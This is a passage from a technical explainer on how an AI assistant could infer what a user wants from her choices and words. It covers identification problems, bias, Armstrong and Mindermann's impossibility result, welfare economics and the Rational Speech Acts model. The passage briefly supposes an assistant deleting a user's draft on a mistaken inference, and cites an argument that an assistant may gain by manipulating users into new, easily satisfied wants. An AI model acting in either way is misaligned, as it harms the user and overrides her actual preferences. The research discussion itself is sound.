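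The effects of percentage changes are usually not identified either. Suppose a government wants to know how many firms would enter a market if it paid 20% of their entry costs. The data don't separately identify a firm's entry costs, its fixed running costs and the scrap value it recovers when it leaves, so analysts often set one of them to zero. In a simulation by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, setting the running costs to zero made firms look more profitable than they were. The estimated entry costs then had to be too high to explain why more firms didn't enter, which exaggerated the effect of a subsidy covering a share of them. Setting the scrap value to zero instead made the estimated entry costs too low or even negative, which can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. These errors would not have affected predictions for a subsidy of a fixed dollar amount.

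Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They used land prices to measure what owners expected to earn in the long run, and rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite changes after an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser.

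Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting how much better or worse off people will be. If all of a user's rewards doubled, every reward function that fits would give the same new choice probabilities, but her gain would depend on h.

### Shocks of unknown distribution

So far the noise has been logit. In a sequence of choices, the noise distribution determines both how choice probabilities convert into differences in value and how much the person expects to gain from being able to choose again later. The $6.93 that the traveller gains from having two equally good flights is specific to logit noise.

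Norets and Tang studied choices between two actions when the noise distribution is unknown but the same in every state. They proved that the distribution affects the choice probabilities only through two numbers per state, the level of noise at which the person switches actions and an average of the noise beyond that level. Some distribution fits a given list of these numbers if, roughly, the average noise between each pair of neighbouring switching points lies between those points. A computer can therefore check whether a candidate set of rewards is compatible with the data without trying distributions one by one.

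They applied this to Rust's bus model, using choice probabilities generated from logit noise. Even when they assumed that the cost of running a bus rises linearly with its mileage, the identified set included parameter values five times as large as the true ones. Without that assumption, it included rewards that differed from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand. Yet for most mileages, the range of predicted choices after a change was narrow compared with the sampling error in a data set of realistic size. An analyst could thus be badly wrong about the operator's costs and still predict fairly well when the operator would replace its engines.

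These results are for a finite number of states. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) shows that when the rewards have a known parametric form, one can rewrite the choice probability as a function of a single index. The estimators developed for one-off choices with an unknown link then also apply to sequences of choices.

All of these models also assume that, once the state is known, the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that analysts make it largely for computational reasons. It would fail, for example, if a traveller had a lasting taste for one airline and the assistant hadn't recorded that taste.

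### People who are still learning

The user may also not yet know what she likes. Someone who has just moved to a new city may try several airlines before settling on one, and her early bookings are weak evidence of her eventual preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analysed what an observer can infer from such a person's actions alone, when only she sees the reward of each action.

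They first assumed only that her average loss from not taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best by always guessing that it is the one she last took. Its total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds hers by at most a fixed amount. But the observer can't learn how much she values the other actions. If she books the same flight every time, she may be indifferent between all the flights or may strongly prefer that one, and no method can rule out either.

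The observer can learn more if she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β and her estimates of her own rewards approach the truth. It can then average her choices over the whole record and convert the frequencies into values as if she had known her preferences all along. Suppose she ends up preferring one flight by $8, but chose between the two at random on her first 20 trips. From the average frequencies, the observer would infer a preference of about $6.28 after 100 trips and about $7.82 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if her own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The guarantee is weak when she rarely takes some actions, because their frequencies are hard to estimate.

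For choices in sequence, the method recovers the long-run values of the actions in each state relative to one another, so the ambiguity about h remains. The Boltzmann formula also doesn't model exploration, as the paper acknowledges. If a traveller books an unfamiliar airline to find out whether she likes it, then under the formula her booking would be evidence that she already does.

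## Systematic bias of an unknown kind

Random errors average out over many orders, but a bias in one direction does not. Suppose the user in the flight example gives her orders in front of colleagues and wants to sound thrifty, so she acts as if the cheaper flight saved *t* dollars more than it does. As before, the assistant sees her order the cheaper flight 30% of the time when it saves $10 and 90% of the time when it saves $30. If the median of the noise is zero, 10 + *t* − *h* must be negative and 30 + *t* − *h* must be positive. The assistant can infer only that *h* − *t* is between $10 and $30, so the value of her hour, *h*, is between 10 + *t* and 30 + *t* dollars. If *t* is $8, that range is $18 to $38. If the assistant knows only that *t* isn't negative, her hour could be worth any amount above $10.

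An assistant that knows what kind of bias it faces can sometimes remove it. For example, a pose that adds the same *t* to every saving acts as a constant bias towards the cheaper flight. If the noise has the same distribution in every situation, this bias cancels when the assistant compares flights with different travel times. In the earlier comparison, two cheaper flights were equally popular, one saving $10 for one extra hour and the other $26 for two. Comparing them still gives a value of $16 per hour, whatever *t* is.

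But she might instead understate the strain of travelling by *t* dollars for every extra hour. The same comparison then gives 10 + *t* − *h* = 26 + 2*t* − 2*h*, so *h* = 16 + *t*. She makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose hour is worth *t* dollars less, whatever flights the assistant offers.

Mistaking one kind of bias for another can reverse the conclusion about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An assistant that assumed she overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

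### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer if the bias might be of any kind. They assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, including those she will never meet, so that data is not a limitation. The observer must decompose this policy into a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

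Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for any R. Even the user's complete policy would therefore be consistent with an hour of her time being worth nothing to her, or $1,000. The policy also rules out few planners, only those that couldn't produce it from any reward function.

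Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that are absurd but very simple. To keep the example short, suppose the user orders without noise.

| Planner | How she chooses | What she wants | What an assistant pursuing that reward would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Places the same orders whatever she wants | Nothing: every flight has reward 0 | Any flight |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Reward 1 for the flight she orders, 0 for the other | The flight she would have ordered |
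| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Reward −1 for the flight she orders, 0 for the other | The flight she would have rejected |

Negating both the planner and the reward turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. This also works on sensible pairs. If the user likes to save time and money and plans fairly well, her orders also fit a person who likes to waste both but plans so perversely that she usually saves them.

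In the airline example, the assistant could have learned whether the traveller wants the lounge or likes the airline by watching her book flights under a different status scheme. New environments don't help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

The ambiguity also affects assistants that influence the behaviour they learn from. Suppose a countdown clock on the booking page makes the user order a more expensive flight. Her orders fit two explanations: she is rational and wants the more expensive flight whenever there is a clock, or her wants stay the same and the clock disrupts her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann define an assistant as overriding a person's reward function if it puts her in situations where she does badly by that function. By this definition, showing her the clock overrides her reward function under the second explanation but not the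 first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an assistant which gives the first explanation even a small probability may gain by manipulating her, if the new want is easy enough to satisfy.

### The cost of not knowing

An assistant doesn't have to settle on one reward function. It could look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show how little this can achieve. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy π,

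max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function would give it at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

Everitt and colleagues study machines that receive false reward signals, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The unknown corruption of the signal corresponds to the unknown planner. To prove the theorem, they pair each reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its mirror image 1 − R. With a suitably mirrored corruption, both produce the same observations. A policy's total rewards under R and 1 − R add up to the number of steps. Its two regrets therefore add up to the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, so at least one regret must be half of that gap or more.

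Suppose, for example, that in a single booking the faster flight has reward 1 and the cheaper one 0, or the other way round. Booking either flight risks a regret of 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of ½ in both cases, and no rule can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for regret as a share of the attainable value, if the set of possible reward functions is rich enough.

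These are worst cases, and an assistant with sensible probabilities for different reward functions might do much better on average. To update those probabilities, though, it needs to know how likely the user's policy is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The formula can't be evaluated without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. The assistant has to get that from somewhere.

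### The argument from simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the usual way around such results, using Occam's razor to give simpler hypotheses a higher probability, doesn't help here. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Given a compatible pair, one more short instruction produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, given the policy, a few more instructions, such as "give reward 1 to the action the policy takes", produce each degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity of any compatible pair. Negation also adds little complexity, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign.

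The argument also requires a sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about what is rational, to be more complex than this. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative reasons for thinking so. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures and individuals. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. A pair that matched one person's judgements would therefore contain information about the judge as well as the behaviour.

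The steps of the argument have different standings:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy, given some planner | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the policy | Theorem |
| No policy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret | Theorem, if every reward function is possible |
| The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
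| A pair and its negation are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

A reasonable language is one in which the conversions described above add at most *c* bits, for some *c* that seems intuitively small. The definition has to exclude some languages because one could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every alternative is extremely long. Translating between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

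In ordinary prediction, enough data eventually outweigh such a fixed amount. Here they never do, because compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so their relative probabilities never change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. Evidence will never favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists could calculate equally well with either theory, whereas two compatible reward functions can lead an assistant to do opposite things.

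A more serious weakness is that "about as simple" is vague. A referee for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected to the submitted version because *c* could be large, and the number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with *c*. The referee still thought the central claim probably held.

Even a small *c* can matter. Under a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. A simplicity prior would therefore do well at avoiding the negated pair if that pair were always ten bits longer, but there is no reason to expect it to be. A planner that minimises its objective takes no more code than one that maximises it, so which pair is shorter depends on details of the language.

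The conjecture is also open to doubt. The shortest program that reproduces every move of a chess computer may well be the computer's own code, which searches ahead and scores positions. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the policy, while a degenerate pair, which must contain the policy plus a few more instructions, could be slightly longer. If the shortest description of human behaviour were of this kind, a simplicity prior might favour the sensible pair. The complexity of anchoring doesn't rule this out, because the degenerate pairs must reproduce every anchoring effect too. Disagreement between human judges supports the conjecture better. If two people know the same policy and divide it differently into wants and mistakes, the policy alone doesn't determine the division.

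Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs still have low complexity when the measure includes running time, though for two of the three they have to assume that the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the planner's complexity excludes the indifferent planner, which has to contain the whole policy, but allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does the reverse, because the greedy and anti-greedy rewards contain the policy. If the two parts had to be about equally complex, a degenerate pair could still qualify by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

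### Evidence from inside the person

All of these results assume that the observer only observes behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two missing tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

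If Alice were a computer program, her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the reader would have to know what the variables in the code represent, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other this way already make assumptions about how people plan.

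### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Such assumptions are about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. They treat their result as a case of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

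The theorem doesn't imply that the assumptions have to be strong. In the flight example, an assistant that assumed *t* was between $0 and $5 would narrow the value of an hour to between $10 and $35. This assumption is weaker than assuming no bias, but much more informative than no assumption at all. The main problem is therefore to find assumptions about human planning that are both credible and strong enough to be useful, which several researchers have tried to do.

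*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) specifies the possible biases in advance and infers them together with the preferences. Its simulated people can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + *kd* after a delay of *d* days. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. A naive planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind as the day approaches, while a sophisticated one does.

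In one example, a person sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Neither a preference for the café nor a preference for doughnuts explains this route unless she made a mistake. A naive planner would take it if she preferred the café but didn't foresee that she would give in to temptation on the way. Her preference for the café can't be much stronger than her preference for doughnuts, or she would have resisted.

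They then tested models on three trips by one person. Two ended at the doughnut shop, and one ended at the café after a detour around the doughnut shop. A model that allowed only for noise inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The model with biases gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought she did. Both figures are close to even odds, and the margin of error for the human judges, seven percentage points, includes 50%. The experiment shows that a plausible bias can invalidate the inference that someone prefers what she chooses most often, but it doesn't establish what this person prefers. Evans and colleagues also judged success by people's intuitions, and they say that researchers need other standards.

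A bias of a known kind can even help identify preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she values more, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias without specifying it in advance. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network learned from 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people navigating grid worlds. Some of these people were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version, for twelve types in total.

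The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They point out that this isn't enough, because a person who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. In one method, they therefore first fitted the planner to tasks with known rewards. In another, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table gives averages over the twelve types. "Reward obtained" is the reward a machine would get by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

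| Method | Reward obtained | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67% | 59% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86% | 61% |
| Learn them together without that start | 3% | 69% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the assumption that people are close to optimal, the method predicted behaviour better than any other for every type of person, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. An analyst who chose the method that best predicted new behaviour would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

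Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed this benefit. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, they obtained 98% of the reward from optimal demonstrators, compared with about 87% using the learned planners. Their full results favor learning the bias more than this comparison does. The exact planner obtained at least 96% from four of the five biased types without noise, so those biases did little harm in these simple worlds. But it obtained only 9% from two of the noisy types, and it averaged 72% over all twelve types.

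More recently, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) obtained fast results in *More Than Irrational* by assuming much more. Their simulated user searches a maze while her memory of what she has seen decays. Their method recovers her rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 observed steps. But it needs to be given the form of the memory loss, the layout of the maze, and policies computed in advance for the user's task. It therefore infers the strength of a bias when the goal is already known, which is much easier than inferring both.

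### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano described the difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any series of observations. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

Christiano's explanation is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, is the wrong one for this purpose. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, the machine has to separate her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour, which predictive accuracy doesn't help it do. Christiano expected a full account of human error to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. He also didn't think it would help to ask what the brain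 is optimised for, since the most likely answer is reproduction, which is not what people mean by their preferences.

He allowed that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubted that they would suffice for designing a city or running a company. Booking flights is closer to a narrow task. Travel time and money are easy to compare, and most people would agree that a user who always takes the worse of two flights is making a mistake. They might disagree about whether the user who wants to sound thrifty is making one. If she values her colleagues' good opinion, *t* is part of what she wants and the assistant should respect it, but if she regrets the orders afterwards, it looks more like a bias.

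### How welfare economists handle conflicting choices

Economists meet the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, cite an argument by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin that choices alone cannot identify preferences. Bernheim and Rangel respond by defining welfare by the choices themselves, without looking for an underlying reward function. An abstract of *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends this approach because it avoids assumptions about people's objectives that might be impossible to verify.

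Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but not how good the options are. Examples are the default option, an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, and the time of the decision. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If her choices conflict, the rule leaves the two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some choice.

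Suppose the user now orders without noise, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of colleagues. The cheaper flight takes an hour longer. She chooses it when alone if it saves at least $20, and in front of colleagues if it saves at least $12. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the faster flight is better for savings below $12 and the cheaper one is better for savings of $20 or more. The rule gives the assistant no ranking for savings of at least $12 but less than $20.

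The rule gives no ranking when orders conflict, but it treats a consistent bias as a preference. If colleagues were always listening, the user would always order the cheaper flight when it saved $12 or more, and the rule would endorse those orders even if her hour was worth $20. The same rule wrongly ranked flour above rice for the shopper who saw only one aisle. But noise can prevent the rule from giving any ranking. In the original example, the user sometimes orders each flight at both savings, so the rule, applied literally, ranks neither flight above the other.

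The rule also depends on judgements that choices can't supply. Someone has to decide that the presence of colleagues is an ancillary condition and not part of what she is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would change if someone else made the decision for her. The colour of a car would stay the same, but the fact that she chose it herself would not. They also let the analyst exclude some choices as poor guides to welfare, but acknowledge that choices alone can't settle which ones to exclude. When a person chooses differently in advance and in the moment, some economists trust the earlier choice and others the later one.

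In 2012, Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant instead started from an explicit theory of how circumstances distort a person's choices, and derived all the preferences that could have produced her choices under that theory. Suppose the theory is that the user always exaggerates the saving, by up to $10, depending on who is listening. Her orders when alone then imply that an hour is worth $20 to $30, and her orders in front of colleagues imply $12 to $22. Both ranges are correct only if an hour is worth $20 to $22. If the theory allowed exaggerations of at most $5, no value would fit both sets of orders, and the analyst would have to reject the theory.

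An equally modest theory, which also fits her choices perfectly, is that she always understates the saving by up to $10, perhaps because she dislikes thinking about money, and by less when colleagues are listening. The orders she gives when alone then imply that an hour is worth $10 to $20, and those she gives in front of colleagues imply $2 to $12, so an hour must be worth $10 to $12.

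## Commands as choices among words

In the examples so far, ordering the cheaper flight has counted as choosing it. But a user first decides which flight she wants and then decides what to say. She can make a mistake in either step, and in the second she also has reasons to prefer one phrase to another, such as saving words.

### Deciding and saying

Suppose the user values an hour of her time at $16 and decides by the logit formula, with β = 0.1 per dollar. The cheaper flight takes an hour longer. Suppose also that she names the wrong flight 5% of the time, whichever she has chosen. The last column shows what an assistant would infer if it knew β but didn't allow for slips in wording.

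| The cheaper flight saves | She wants it | She orders it | Inferred value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 37% | $15.37 |
| $30 | 80% | 77% | $17.80 |
| $100 | 99.98% | 95% | $70.60 |

Unlike errors in deciding, these slips don't become rare as the stakes rise. When the cheaper flight saves $100, she almost never wants the faster one, but she still asks for it in one order out of twenty. An assistant that assumes a logit with no slips infers from this rate that the cheaper flight is only $29 better for her, and therefore that she values her time at about $71 an hour.

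Slips that are equally likely in both directions don't move the point at which she orders each flight half the time, so the median restriction still holds. If the savings vary enough, the maximum score estimator would recover the $16. If she says "cheaper" out of habit, the 50% point moves, as it did for the user who wanted to sound thrifty.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

The standard model of how people choose their words is the Rational Speech Acts framework. Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and other cognitive scientists developed it from 2012 on, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets out its three layers. In the notation used here, u is an utterance and w is what the speaker has in mind, which in this case is what the user wants.

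The literal listener considers only whether the words are true:

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker imagines this listener and tends to pick words that would lead the listener to w:

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α[ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)]).

The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the words to the speaker's meaning:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w).

C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α plays the same role for words that β plays for flights. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes the middle layer as a speaker who is more likely to choose an utterance the more useful it is, while avoiding needless effort. The model explains why people who hear "I ate some of the cookies" conclude that the speaker didn't eat all of them. If she had, she would probably have said "all", which would have been more precise.

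Jeon and colleagues' account of feedback as a choice from an implicit set, described earlier, treats commands, corrections and demonstrations alike:

| Feedback | What the person could have done instead | What the robot takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | Any path that avoids the rug, all equally likely |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Pushed it by a different amount or in a different direction | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new point |
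| Demonstrating a path | Demonstrated any other path | That path |

In each case, the probability of the feedback depends on the average reward of the behaviour it leads to, according to the Boltzmann formula. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's reward function, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough.

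Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". Standing still would comply, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. A robot that considers what else the person could have said will therefore keep moving towards its goal. Jeon and colleagues say their formula for language is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. In the standard version of that model, the speaker wants the listener to believe the right thing, while in theirs she wants it to do the right thing. She can choose different words depending on which aim she has, as the experiments below show.

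### "The cheapest"

Suppose a user tells her booking assistant to book "the cheapest" flight. Half of all users want the cheapest flight however long it takes. The other half would mind if it were much slower, and could say "the cheapest, unless it's much slower". This longer sentence takes c more effort to say. It would be false for the first group, so they always say "the cheapest".

A literal listener who hears "the cheapest" thinks it equally likely that the user would mind, so the phrase has a usefulness of ln ½ for a user who would. The longer sentence leaves no doubt and has a usefulness of ln 1 − c, or −c. By the speaker formula, a user who would mind says "the cheapest" with probability

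1 / (1 + exp(α(ln 2 − c))).

The pragmatic listener's conclusion depends heavily on α and c:

| α | c | A user who would mind says "the cheapest" | Belief that a user who says "the cheapest" would mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 79% | 44% |
| 4 | 2 | 99% | 50% |

When extra words carry no penalty, a more rational speaker is more likely to add the caveat, so its absence is strong evidence that she wouldn't mind a slow flight. When the penalty exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), a more rational speaker is less likely to add it, and the listener learns almost nothing from its absence. Raising the rationality parameter α from 1 to 4 therefore makes the listener less confident that she would mind a slow flight when there is no penalty, and more confident when the penalty is above ln 2.

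If the median of the noise is zero, the flight that a user orders more often is the better one for her. This rule can fail for sentences, because longer ones take more effort to say. A user may say "the cheapest" 99% of the time even though the longer sentence describes her wishes better. The extra effort acts like a constant bias towards the shorter sentence.

Suppose an assistant knows that a third of the users who would mind say only "the cheapest". This fixes α(ln 2 − c) at ln 2, but α and c could still be 1 and 0, or 4 and 0.52. Under either pair, the chance that someone who says "the cheapest" would mind is 25%, so the assistant doesn't need to know which pair is right in this situation, but it does in others. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of user. One kind wants the cheapest flight regardless, and the other three would mind a slow flight, a night flight and a small airline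 respectively. "The cheapest" is true of all four, so its usefulness falls to ln ¼. If c is the same as before for each caveat, a user with one of these objections leaves it out 20% of the time under the first pair of values and 3% under the second. The chance that someone who says "the cheapest" has an unstated objection is then 38% or 8%. The assistant could then estimate α and c separately by observing how often users leave out the caveat in this second situation, provided that both values are the same in the two situations.

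*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that analysts often base the cost of an utterance on its length or frequency, but have no comparable basis for choosing α. The number of layers is also uncertain. A speaker may imagine a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, and that listener may imagine a speaker who does the same. The introduction reports that researchers have found the effects of extra layers and a higher α too similar to separate using the data. Sumers and colleagues had a related problem, because their speaker and listener each had a rationality parameter. They fixed the listener's at 3 and varied only the speaker's. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) finds that when speaker and listener keep adjusting to each other and α is below 1, the speaker ends up conveying nothing. The speaker then chooses each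 utterance with probability proportional to exp(−αC(u)), where α and the cost C(u) appear only as a product.

This example is also unrealistic because the assistant knows that half of all users would mind a much slower flight. In practice it would see only the users' words. If 20% of users add the caveat, at least 20% would mind, but the share could be anything up to 100%. Among the users who say "the cheapest", the share who would mind could therefore be anything from none to all. Seeing how users react when they get a slow flight would narrow this range.

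### Words for now and words for later

The speaker's aim matters because a user who cares only about getting a good flight will mention an objection only if it is likely to make a difference. Suppose a much slower flight would be $20 worse for her, and adding a caveat about slow flights takes effort she values at 50 cents. On a route where the cheapest flight is much slower 2% of the time, leaving out the caveat makes her 40 cents worse off on average, so she leaves it out. On a route where the cheapest flight is much slower half the time, leaving it out makes her $10 worse off on average, so she adds it. An assistant can therefore infer more from her silence on the second route than on the first.

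Lin and colleagues modeled the two steps separately for their flight-booking game. The speaker first picks a flight by the Boltzmann formula and then picks words. Some of her words serve to identify that flight ("the one with the most stops"), and others describe her preferences in general ("anything but American"). Lin and colleagues gave each purpose a weight of one half.

They collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Each player's preferences were eight numbers, one for each feature of a flight. They tested how often the inferred preferences identified the best of three flights that the assistant hadn't seen before, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. A model that used only the flight the speaker meant was right 52.8% of the time, one that used only her description of her preferences was right 57.8% of the time, and the combined model was right 59.1% of the time. An assistant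 that knew three of the eight numbers exactly and nothing about the other five would be right 60.2% of the time.

The words were most valuable early in a game, because players tended to mention their strongest preferences first. Later, players often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight still provided information about all eight features. An assistant that always used the better of the two single-source models for each utterance would have reached 62.9%, so part of the difficulty is telling the two purposes apart.

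These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best. Unlike real users, the players could also see their preferences listed as numbers, so they made few errors in deciding what they wanted, and the model assumed that they made none.

In Sumers and colleagues' account, whether people give instructions or describe what is good depends on the "horizon", the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing the utterance. An instruction such as "take the spotted red one" is best for a single decision, while a description such as "blue ones are bad" is better if the listener will later make decisions alone.

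In their experiment, 99 people played guides who advised tourists picking mushrooms. Each guide advised 28 tourists and could see whether each would visit one, two or four patches. For each tourist, the guide chose one utterance from a menu of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, which gave 2,772 utterances in all. As the model predicted, the guides preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

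The researchers then compared artificial listeners by the average reward they would earn in future patches, where always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon, whether or not it was correct, earned 0.83 and 0.91. One that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon from the words earned 0.94. Inferring the horizon could work slightly better than knowing it because the guides didn't always speak as the theory predicted for their horizon.

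The guides also departed from the theory by often choosing the true description when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. A speaker who cares only about the listener's choices should exaggerate in such cases, for instance by giving spots a value of +2 when the true value is +1. If users are as truthful as the guides, an assistant can take their descriptions more literally than the model allows. But the assistant would need to know that they are, and a customer who says she "never" flies with a stop may be less careful about the truth than a guide picking from a menu.

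### Literal and pedagogic speakers

A pragmatic listener does badly if people choose their words less carefully than it assumes. Suppose users who would mind a much slower flight pick at random between the two sentences that are true for them. When a user says "the cheapest", there is then a 33% chance that she would mind. A listener that assumes α = 4 and c = 0 estimates that chance at 6% and books the slow flight with too much confidence.

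Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that the person it is learning from is literal or pedagogic when it doesn't know which she is. A literal person simply pursues her goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes. Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

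The proof assumes that the robot and the person have the same payoff. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as a literal person with the same robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a literal person would do no better with a pedagogic robot. The proof holds for any kind of irrationality, as long as trying to teach the literal robot doesn't make things worse.

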